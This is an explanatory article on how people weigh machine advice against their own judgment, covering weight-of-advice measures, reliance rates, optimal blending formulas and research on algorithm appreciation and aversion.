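# How people weigh machine advice against their own judgment

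## How is the weight people give to advice measured?

Advice taking is a field of judgment research that studies how people revise an opinion after they learn someone else's. For most of the field's history the adviser was another person, such as an expert or a stranger who had answered the same quiz, but increasingly it is a machine. A doctor sees a program's reading of a scan next to her own, a manager gets a forecast from company software, and someone with a legal question asks a chatbot. The person usually makes the final decision and has to choose how far to move from the answer they would have given alone. They can go wrong by moving too little when the advice is good or by moving so far that they adopt the machine's mistakes.

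Whether people get this right is a question about amounts, so it needs a measure of how far they moved.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Psychologists mostly use the judge-adviser experiment. A person answers a question alone, then sees advice, then gives a final answer. The experimenter compares the person's two answers.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran a typical advice-taking experiment. Twenty-seven students each estimated the flight distances between sixty pairs of European capitals. On every trial, the student typed an estimate and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. The screen then showed the estimate of an adviser, supposedly an earlier participant who had ranked 7th out of 100 on the same task. The student then typed a second estimate and confidence rating. Students had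 an incentive to be accurate because the five most accurate won cinema vouchers.

The adviser was fictional. A program generated the advice by shifting the student's own first estimate up or down by 5% to 75%, which gave the experimenters exact control over the gap between answer and advice. Because the advice carried no independent information about the real distances, experiments like this can show how far people move toward advice but not how far they should.

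The usual summary of a trial is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the first answer is 40, the advice is 60 and the final answer is 50. The person has moved 10 of the 20 units between their own answer and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Staying at 40 would give 0, and moving to 60 would give 1. The formula treats the final answer as a blend, in this case half advice and half first answer. The weight has no units, so researchers can compare an experiment on kilometres with one on calories.

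### Where the ratio misleads

The formula becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer, because the denominator approaches zero. Suppose the first answer is 40, the advice is 41 and the final answer is 43. The person may just have had second thoughts, but the formula gives a weight of 3. If the advice is exactly 40, the weight is undefined. Researchers often drop these close cases. For instance, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) left out rounds with a gap of under five units when they averaged weights in a forecasting game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*.

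Dropping those cases loses information, though. When the advice was closest to their own estimate, the students in the flight-distance experiment kept that estimate about 80% of the time, which scores as zero weight, yet their confidence rose. They had used the advice as a second opinion that agreed with them, but the formula counted it as ignored. Schultze and colleagues also found that the weight rose steeply and then slowly declined as the advice moved further from the first answer. An average weight therefore depends partly on how far the advice was from people's first answers, which makes comparisons between experiments less reliable than the 0-to-1 scale suggests.

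Weights can also fall below 0 or above 1. With a first answer of 40 and advice of 60, a final answer of 35 gives a weight of −0.25, and a final answer of 70 gives 1.5. Such values occur in under 5% of cases, and researchers usually replace them with 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Someone who moved away from the advice then gets the same weight as someone who never read it. The practical effect seems small, since the replacement changed no average in Liu and Sinchaisri's data by more than 0.02.

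Averaging the weights is a bigger problem, because very different responses to advice can produce the same average. If ten people each give the advice a weight of 0.4, the average is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if six of them ignore the advice and four adopt it outright, although nobody then gave it a weight close to 0.4. Real data look much like a mixture of these two patterns. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, noted that people tend either to choose between their own estimate and the adviser's or to average the two. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, found three peaks in the weights from the studies they reanalysed, one at 0, one at 1 and one in between. The weights of 0 pull the average down heavily.

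Their remedy is to model two steps. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only a person who compromises then decides how far to move toward the advice. This model changes the interpretation of some older results. In one well-known set of experiments, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. Himmelstein and Budescu found that this happened because participants were more likely to adopt the algorithm's number outright, not because of the size of their compromises.

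Even the way the weights are averaged can change the result. In a study by Liu and Sinchaisri, 69 participants played a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. The advice carried one of three labels: the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert. Liu and Sinchaisri computed the weights in two ways from the same rounds.

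| Label on the advice | Average of individual weights | One weight fitted to all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The human expert ranks first and the enterprise AI last by average weight, but the enterprise AI ranks first by fitted weight. The rankings differ because the fit counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between the player's first answer and the advice. For example, if a player ignores advice 10 units away and then moves 80 units towards advice 100 units away, the average weight is 0.4 and the fitted weight is 0.79. Neither ranking is strong evidence in this experiment, because the figures are very uncertain and the three labels went with different tasks in a fixed order. But a paper that reported only one measure could have presented either ranking as a clear result.

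Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, argue for replacing the ratio with regression weights that allow for differences between individuals. The ratio still has some value, however. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues*, reanalyzed open data from three experiments with 344 people in all. They found that studies of advice taking measure a person's susceptibility to advice with high reliability, while measures of anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, had no reliability. Something about how individuals respond to advice therefore seems to be stable, and averaging over a whole group loses that information.

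### The habit of discounting advice

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people. Subject to the cautions above, the mean weight was 0.39, so people moved on average about two fifths of the way to the advice.

The natural benchmark is a weight of 0.5. If two people guess independently and are about equally good, their errors partly cancel, so the midpoint tends to be more accurate than either guess. Psychologists call giving advice less weight than this egocentric discounting, the habit of favouring one's own view. The benchmark only suits advisers who are about as accurate as the judge. For a very accurate machine, the deserved weight, the one that would make final answers most accurate, can be far higher.

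Information about the adviser that hinted at the quality of the advice was the only thing that predicted the weight independently of everything else in the analysis. Age, gender and how individualist the country was made no difference. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards advisers with a neutral description and 48% towards those who sounded good. Even 48% looks low when the judge believes the adviser is better than they are. The percentages compare advisers by how they were described. Bailey and colleagues could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the effect sizes and left it out of the combined analysis, so their result provides little evidence about whether people notice good advice when nobody labels it.

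The true average may be lower than 0.39. The spread of published results suggested that some studies with low weights were never published, and cutting negative weights to zero also raises the average slightly. Weights also varied widely between experiments and between conditions within the same experiment. When the adviser was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on matters of opinion or guesswork.

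One common explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons behind their own answer but can't see the adviser's. Another is that they think they are better than others. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* describes an experiment that tested both. Participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate, but averaged when they combined other people's estimates, even though the feedback about past accuracy was identical. Discounting therefore seems to depend on one of the estimates being the person's own. Neither explanation adequately accounted for why participants gave their own opinions too much weight.

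### When the answer is a choice

Many machines give a category instead of a number. For example, they classify a mole as cancerous or not. Experiments can still record people's answers before and after they see the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and answered again. Because people can't move partway from yes to no, researchers count answers instead of calculating the weight of advice.

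The simplest count is the switch rate, here the share of disagreements in which the person goes over to the machine's answer. Disagreements are the only cases that count, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, a person who already had the machine's answer gives no sign of having relied on it. Two more rates bring in the truth:

- The over-reliance rate is the share of disagreements with a wrong machine in which the person switches.
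- The under-reliance rate is the share of disagreements with a right machine in which the person stays put.

The switch rate alone doesn't show how well a person tells good advice from bad. In a hypothetical example, Anna and Ben each disagree with a machine on 20 two-option questions. The machine is right on 12 of them, so the person's own first answer is right on the other 8. Anna switches to the machine's answer on 9 of the 12 and 5 of the 8, while Ben switches on all 12 and 2 of the 8. Both switch on 14 of the 20 questions, but Anna ends up with 12 right answers and Ben with 18.

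| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Over-reliance rate | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Under-reliance rate | 3 of 12 (25%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Right final answers | 12 | 18 |

Anna gets 9 right by switching and 3 by holding firm, for a total of 12. She would have scored the same by following the machine every time without reading the questions. Ben scores 18, the highest possible score with 14 switches. The lowest is 6, for someone who follows the machine in all 8 of its errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that the range of possible final accuracy is widest when the share of advice people follow equals the share that is correct. In its example, that range runs from 33.3% to 100%. Matching trust to the machine's average accuracy therefore guarantees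 little about the accuracy of people's final decisions.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds on this by splitting the loss into two parts. One comes from relying on the machine too much or too little overall, and the other from failing to distinguish cases where the machine is more likely to be right from cases where the person is. If we assume for simplicity that a perfect judge could always tell these cases apart, that judge would switch 12 times and score 20. Anna and Ben each switch 14 times, so each loses 2 points to excess reliance. Anna loses another 6 to poor discrimination between cases, and Ben loses none.

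Real people look worse than either of them, and in a different way. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the machine disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time, an under-reliance rate of 66%. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time, an over-reliance rate of 20%. This looks very much like the habit of discounting advice, carried over to machines.

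By a rough calculation, the machine disagreed with people and was right in about 21 of every hundred cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. People ended up right in some 17 or 18 of those 34 cases. They would have been right in 21 if they had always followed the machine, and in 13 if they had always ignored it. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they switched more often when the machine was right, but not well enough to make up for their reluctance to switch. Berger and colleagues also conclude, using a formal model, that people rely too little on advice overall and distinguish poorly between good and bad advice.

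It matters whether an intervention changes how often people follow advice or how well they spot its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that drew on both photographs and specifications. Participants followed the advice more when they were shown that the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, including when the advice was wrong. Measuring only how often people took the advice would have shown a rise in trust, but not that they were no better at spotting errors.

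Researchers also differ in how they count "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three competing schemes. Under the oldest, a person who is wrong at first, sees wrong advice and stays wrong is over-relying. A newer scheme, about as common in the review, excludes this case because the advice changed nothing.

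*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, used a loose definition of over-reliance. It counted every wrong answer on a question where the AI system was wrong, so even the control group, which saw no AI suggestions, received an over-reliance rate. That group's rate was significantly lower, and the difference can reasonably be attributed to the advice. But the average rates alone, 66% for tutors and 74% for online participants, mostly can't be used to tell people the AI misled from people who would have been wrong anyway.

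### Two questions about trust

Researchers use these measures to study two questions that are easily confused: whether people trust machines more than they trust other people, and whether people trust machines as much as the machines' accuracy warrants.

Experimenters can compare trust in machines with trust in people by labeling the same advice as coming from a machine or from a person and seeing which version people give more weight. Preferring the human's advice is called algorithm aversion, and preferring the machine's is called algorithm appreciation. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right answers, but finding out whether the trust is warranted requires both the right answers and the errors that person and machine each make alone.

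People can prefer machine advice to human advice and still give it too little weight. Someone who gives a machine's advice a weight of 0.45 and a human adviser's 0.35 shows algorithm appreciation, but is relying on the machine far too little if it is accurate enough to deserve 0.8. Someone else may prefer human advice and still rely far too much on an inaccurate machine.

Clinicians often prefer their own judgment to a statistical algorithm, but this may well reflect a general tendency to discount advice rather than a specific aversion to algorithms. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) notes that discounting is among the most consistent findings about advice of any kind, whereas aversion to algorithms in particular appears in some studies and reverses in others. Nobody has yet directly compared how clinicians respond to human and algorithmic advice.

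## How much weight does a machine's advice deserve?

Moving 39% of the way towards advice is too little only if the advice deserved more weight. For numerical estimates, a formula gives the deserved weight based on how large the person's errors usually are, how large the machine's are, and how strongly the two sets of errors are correlated.

### The best weight for an estimate

Let h be the person's typical error and a the machine's, each calculated as the square root of the average squared error. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 when the person's error gives no clue to the machine's, and nears 1 when the two almost always miss in the same direction and in proportion. We assume that both are unbiased, meaning that neither runs too high or too low on average.

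A person who gives the advice a weight of w keeps a share 1 − w of their own error and takes on a share w of the machine's. The average squared error of the final answer is then

(1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rha + w²a²

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve, and the bottom of the U lies at

deserved weight = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on blending pairs of forecasts.

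Suppose a shop manager's sales forecasts typically miss by 20 units and a program's by 10. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the program's forecast is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8. At that weight her typical error is 8.9, which is lower than the program's 10, so her own forecast is worth including even though it is twice as far off. If she moves only 0.4 of the way toward the program's forecast, which is about what people do in experiments, her typical error is 12.6. That is much better than 20, but worse than if she had copied the program.

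| Program's typical error | Correlation | Deserved weight | Her error at that weight | Her error at a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 14.1 | 14.4 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.20 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 20.0 | 24.3 |

Moving 0.4 of the way adds almost nothing to her typical miss when the adviser is as good as she is (14.4 against 14.1). It adds more when the adviser is much better. With a program that typically misses by 40, the deserved weight is 0.2, and a weight of 0.4 leaves her at 20, the same as if she had never seen the advice. Because the U-shaped curve is symmetric, doubling the deserved weight always cancels the gain, and going further does harm. Someone who always moves 0.4 of the way therefore benefits from any adviser who deserves more than 0.2. The players in Liu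 and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, whose average weights were around 0.4, did make more accurate forecasts on average in every block of the game.

Correlation matters because blending lets errors cancel, and errors in the same direction don't cancel. At a correlation of 0.5, the more accurate program should get a weight of 1, so the manager's forecast adds nothing. At higher correlations, the formula gives the program a weight above 1. Her final forecast would then lie beyond the program's number, on the side away from her own, though few people would trust an estimated correlation enough to do that.

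People and language models do seem to make correlated errors in real forecasts. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports strong positive correlations on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and more modest ones on a set of social-science studies. The researchers tried to make the correlation negative by prompting the models, for example to reason against the human view or to draw on different information, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task succeeded.

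In practice a forecaster has to estimate h, a and r from past errors, and poor estimates can make the combined forecast worse. Wang and colleagues describe a long-standing puzzle in forecasting: a simple average, which needs no estimates, often beats weights that should in theory be better. But a simple average can do worse than a much better adviser alone. The manager's typical error would be 11.2, higher than the program's. When errors are uncorrelated, averaging beats the better forecaster only if the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. The formula also treats forecasts that are too high and too low as equally bad. If running out of stock costs the shop more than having some left over, the best weight can be quite different.

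### The best answer to a two-option question

For choices, the calculation uses odds. Suppose a person is 70% sure of A, which is odds of 7 to 3, and a machine that is right 80% of the time answers B. The machine is four times as likely to answer B when B is true as when A is true, so the person should multiply B's side of the odds by four. The odds become 7 to 12, which makes B 63% likely, and the person should switch. If the machine is right only 60% of the time, the odds become 14 to 9 in favour of A, and the person should stay with A.

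In this simple case, a person should switch whenever the machine's accuracy is higher than their own confidence. This rule assumes that the person is right 70% of the time when they feel 70% sure. It also assumes that the machine is equally accurate whichever answer is true, and that its evidence is separate from the person's.

Both assumptions about the machine can fail badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. The machine is right about 99% of the time overall, but a patient it flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the doctor independently flags the same patient, the chance rises to 83.1%. If the doctor and machine always flagged the same patients because they relied on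 the same shadow on the same scan, the doctor's flag would add no information and the chance would stay at 6.5%.

Most real cases lie somewhere between separate and identical evidence. Take 100 questions on which a person is right 70 times and a machine 80 times:

| | Separate evidence | Partly shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the machine right | 24 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 5 |
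| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |

With separate evidence, the machine is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, the same 63% as before. With partly shared evidence, it is right in 15 of 20, or 75%, so a person has more reason to defer to a better machine when their evidence overlaps. But overlap also makes agreement less reassuring. When the two agree, they are right 90% of the time with separate evidence and only 81% with partly shared evidence.

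The correlation in the second column, about 0.5, is a little higher than those researchers have measured between people and models. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to tell real from synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. Whether people were right correlated weakly with whether any one model was right (0.26 to 0.34), while the models correlated strongly with each other (0.66 to 0.84). *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between human raters and a model on a set of AI-safety questions, and 0.60 between two models. The raters' most common answer was right 62.5% of the time and the model was right 65.3% of the time, but someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78% or 79%. With a second model in place of the raters, that person would have scored about 75%. A second opinion from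 another machine therefore seems to be worth less than you would expect from its accuracy.

The stakes can also change the probability at which a person should switch decisions. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, describe a traveller who loses most by booking a flight that turns out to be late. With the payoffs in their example, the traveller should refuse to book once the chance of a delay passes about 36%, even though the flight will probably still be on time at that point.

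### Why one weight doesn't fit every case

So far the manager and the program have each had a fixed typical error, so one weight suited every forecast. The right weight varies from forecast to forecast when the manager sometimes has private information, meaning useful facts that the program lacks.

Suppose the program forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas for both Tuesday and Saturday. The manager knows nothing special about Tuesday and guesses 120, which is 20 too high. For Saturday, she knows about a festival next door that will add 60 sales and isn't in the program's data. Her guess about ordinary demand is again 20 too high, so she guesses 180. The best forecasts are 100 for Tuesday and 160 for Saturday, so the program's advice deserves a weight of 1 on Tuesday and 0.25 on Saturday. If she splits the difference both times, she gets 110 and 140, which gives the program too little weight on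 Tuesday and too much on Saturday.

She doesn't need a weight here, because she could add 60 for the festival to the program's 100. That drops her own noisy guess about ordinary demand, which the program predicts better, and keeps the one piece of information she has that the program lacks.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people instead tend to blend their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this model naïve advice weighting and tested it in an online experiment where participants forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

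In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. Error fell by 25%. This fix is simple, and it makes sense that it works, since the manager can't add what the program lacks until she knows what it has. In a third experiment, they pushed participants to stop weighting the algorithm's advice against their own judgment and to depart from it only because of their private information. That cut error by 34%.

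Earlier experiments with students and online workers, reported in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, support the same conclusion. The researchers compared asking people for a full forecast with asking only for an adjustment that reflected their private information. The adjustments led to more accurate predictions. The advantage was larger when people used the public data, which the algorithm already had, inconsistently, and smaller when they used their private information inconsistently. In the researchers' model, the two methods do equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster.

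Other evidence also suggests that people don't adjust much to what advice is worth. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, paid participants for accurate guesses and found that advice moved the guesses regardless of what participants believed about its quality. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, by contrast, people did move further towards advisers who sounded good, but the difference looks small compared with deserved weights, which can run from 0 to 1.

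People have a similar problem when they choose between their own answer and a machine's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They followed the AI slightly too often overall, but this did little harm. Nearly all of the avoidable loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The paper also covers an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than people that even a perfect judge of when to follow it would have gained little from the human answers. Judging when to follow the AI matters most when the person and the AI each have information that the other lacks.

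People outside the laboratory may have private information worth acting on, or may only think they do. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American car parts chain. Letting staff adjust the forecasts that fed the inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gains were greatest for products with high margins, products with little sales history and products from large suppliers. An algorithm is likely to lack information about products with little sales history, so the result fits the theory quite well. However, the result is about profit, and the study also found that forecast accuracy alone was a poor guide to profit.

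### When good information makes decisions worse

A machine can have useful information and still leave its user worse off. Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of the machine's information − cost of combining it badly

The value of advice is how much it would improve the answers of a perfect reasoner who knew only what the person knows. This value can be small even when the machine is accurate. A program that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very accurate but add almost nothing to what the expert already knows. The loss from using advice imperfectly depends on how far the person's final answers are from the perfect reasoner's. If the loss is larger than the value, the person would have done better without the advice.

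To work out when this happens, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of equally good clues. The person and the machine each see some of the clues and average them, and whichever has more clues is more accurate. The key quantity is the overlap, the share of the machine's clues that the person already has, which equals r × a / h in the symbols above.

This explains two rows of the manager's table, both with a correlation of 0.5. When the program typically misses by 10, it has four times as many clues as she does, including all of hers, so she adds nothing. When the program typically misses by 40, she already has all of its clues, so its advice deserves no weight.

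Amin and colleagues then assume the person has one flaw, which economists call correlation neglect. The person knows how accurate both sides are but treats the two opinions as independent, so counts the shared clues twice. Experiments have found this flaw in several settings, including among radiologists who used AI predictions. A manager with this flaw would give the second program a weight of 0.2 instead of 0, and her typical error would rise from 20 to 21.2.

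The best arrangement depends on the overlap and on the machine's strength, meaning the number of clues the machine has for each clue the person has. The table applies the formulas to a person whose background knowledge is worth as much as their clues about the case.

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with advice does best | Machine alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
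| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Even a weak machine helps if the overlap is under a half. Above a half, it does harm, because the person gains few new clues and double-counts many old ones. In the middle row, giving the person advice is the best arrangement only within a narrow range, when the machine's typical error is between about 21% larger and 5% smaller than the person's.

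A perfect reasoner with the advice would never do worse than the machine alone, so the last column is entirely a result of double counting. Amin and colleagues conclude that as machines improve, they will eventually overtake assisted people in every field unless people get better at using them. This conclusion is uncertain because it relies on the overlap staying constant as machines improve, which they derive by assuming that a machine picks up new clues at random from a fixed pool. New sensors or a change in how people work would alter the overlap. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real work to later research, so it isn't clear which row of the table describes a field such as radiology.

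The person in this model is also better informed than most, because she knows how accurate the machine is. Her only mistake is to treat its evidence as separate from her own. Someone who always moves 0.4 of the way toward the machine's answer, however accurate the machine is, would do worse than she does in both of the manager's cases when the correlation is 0.5. The typical error would be 24.3 instead of 21.2 with the poor program, and 14.4 instead of 10.6 with the good one.

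### What an uninformed user can be blamed for

Users rarely know h, a or r, so they can give advice less weight than it deserves without having reasoned badly.

Hullman and colleagues propose telling the two apart by comparing a person's decision with the best response to the information the person had, not with the outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a sensible forecast has made no mistake, even if the day stays dry. By this standard, researchers can call participants biased only if a perfect reasoner could have found the best answer from what the participants saw.

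Most experiments don't give participants enough information to find the best answer. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them it made sense to ask whether decisions were good. All 39 reported some flaw in what people did, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. In one of their illustrations, participants learn that a model predicts flight delays with 80% accuracy and see its confidence for each flight, but nobody tells them how often flights are late. As in the rare disease example, a participant who doesn't know the base rate can't work out how likely a particular warning is to be right, so it is unfair to call them over-reliant for following a wrong one.

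Hullman and colleagues list four ways a decision can go wrong: a person may start from mistaken beliefs, misread the display, update their beliefs badly, or choose badly given what they now believe. A user who doesn't know the machine's accuracy is mainly at risk of starting from mistaken beliefs.

Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that the program typically misses by 10 or by 40, with errors unrelated to hers. The program's advice deserves a weight of 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, but her best single weight is only 0.32, well below the midpoint of 0.5. Squared error rises steeply with the size of a miss, so the risk of relying on a bad program counts for more than the chance of a good one. Some of the discounting in advice experiments may therefore be reasonable caution by people who knew little about their adviser. That can't be the whole explanation, because people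 also discounted others' estimates when they had identical feedback about past accuracy.

It is still fair to blame the manager for ignoring an accuracy figure on her screen, or for treating the program's agreement as independent confirmation when she knows it used her sales notes. Never adjusting her forecast is also hard to defend, since that is right only if the program is worthless or has no information that she lacks. She is less clearly to blame for not adding the festival's 60 sales. If she knew that the program had no calendar of local events, she should have added them. If nobody told her what data it uses, the fault lies more with whoever set it up. Her ignorance becomes a weaker excuse once she has seen many of the program's forecasts next to the actual sales, though she can learn little from any single comparison.

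## On which tasks do people follow machines more readily than people?

People who don't know how accurate an adviser is have to guess, often knowing only whether it is a person or a machine and what the question is about. Experiments have found that this guess sometimes favours the machine and sometimes the person. For decades, most researchers believed that it went against the machine, and stories to that effect became accepted wisdom long before anyone ran experiments. In 1954, for example, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on how statistical formulas predict better than human experts, and the experts who heard about the results were sceptical.

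### One number, two labels

The best-known evidence that people favour machines comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). In its judge-adviser experiments, lay people all saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true because the advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and taking an average is a simple algorithm.

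In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. In another, 215 people forecast the positions of ten songs on the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart. In a matchmaking experiment, 286 people read about Julia or Mike, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. A later experiment repeated the weight-guessing task with a new group, mostly students.

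| Task | Weight under the human label | Weight under the algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight, new group | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In every task, people gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labeled as coming from people, by 0.12 to 0.16. The gap varied little with the task, although Logg and colleagues had chosen tasks ranging from objective to very subjective. When 119 researchers in the field predicted the matchmaking result, with a $100 prize to encourage accuracy, they expected people to give the advice labeled as human 0.14 more weight on average. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than those of graduate students.

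The human advisers in these experiments were strangers with no special skill. In the repeat of the weight-guessing task, 39 of 52 people chose to see an estimate from an algorithm rather than from one other participant. That seems sensible if you think a formula probably beats a random stranger, but it is weak evidence about whether people would choose the algorithm over a doctor. Studies that find aversion to algorithms often compare them with a more expert human. In an experiment by Promberger and Baron (2006), people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Logg and colleagues object that such comparisons are hard to interpret because it isn't clear how much weight a single expert deserves. The objection is fair, but some of the apparent difference between tasks may still be a difference between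 the human advisers.

People are less keen to follow an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment rather than another person's. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose estimate of airline passenger numbers would determine their bonus. Some chose between an algorithm and another participant, others between an algorithm and themselves. The preference for the algorithm was weaker in the second group, even though people chose before making an estimate they could become attached to. This fits people's general tendency to discount advice. The best-known paper on algorithm aversion, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), was about people who had just watched an algorithm make mistakes, so it doesn't show a general dislike of machines.

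### Capable and impersonal

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) proposes that people prefer a machine when they see it as more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personalization, meaning human sensitivity or an approach fitted to the individual. If either condition fails, they prefer a person.

To test this, the researchers gathered more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, that compared responses to AI and to humans in a specific setting. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for personalization. The researchers then sorted the results into four groups.

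MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, an article about the research, reports that people tend to prefer AI's answer when forecasting a product's sales or working out the period of a painting, because they think AI is capable of these tasks and don't feel they need a personal approach. They prefer a human for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films because they want a personal approach, although AI is at least as good as people at both. Running an experiment on human participants needs little personalization, but people don't think AI is up to it.

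The standard measure in this literature is Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to the machine and to the human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. Positive values mean that people responded more favourably to the machine. The table gives three versions of the analysis, which the researchers ran to check that their result didn't depend on a single method.

| How coders saw the task | Groups split at the median rating | Eight outliers removed | Higher-quality studies only |
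|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, impersonal | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| AI more capable, personal | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| AI less capable, personal | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| AI less capable, impersonal | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

In all three versions, only the top row is positive, and the preference for machines there is small. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen person who got the machine responded more favourably than a randomly chosen person who got the human about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. For a d of −0.70, the figure is 31%.

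Aversion is strongest on impersonal tasks where AI seems less capable, which fail only one of the two conditions, rather than on tasks that fail both. So people seem to require both conditions before they favor AI, rather than growing more averse with each condition a task fails. This matches what Qin and colleagues predicted, since their account specifies only whether each group of tasks should show appreciation or aversion, not how much.

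The account predicts averages much better than it predicts single experiments. In the first version, the researchers expect 80% of new results in the top group to fall between −0.26 and 0.66. This means that roughly calculated, more than a quarter of experiments on tasks that meet both conditions would still find that people prefer humans. Published and unpublished studies differ by about 0.8 in the two groups of personal tasks, and in opposite directions, so those averages are less reliable than they appear.

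I would trust the ratings less than the sorting.

The coders hadn't taken part in the original studies, which date from 2000 to 2022. Someone who took part in 2000 may have had a very different idea of what computers could do.

### Does it matter whether a task is subjective?

An older explanation is that people reject machines on subjective tasks, where taste or feeling matters, and accept them when there is a fact to get right. Some early studies supported it. Logg and colleagues review work in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. On logic problems, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) found that people agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a human.

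Qin and colleagues tested something close to this explanation. Thirteen coders rated 93 decision settings on how much each involved logical reasoning and how much each involved emotions. The researchers then reran their analysis with these ratings in place of capability, personalization or both. None of the new pairings identified a group of tasks on which people reliably preferred machines.

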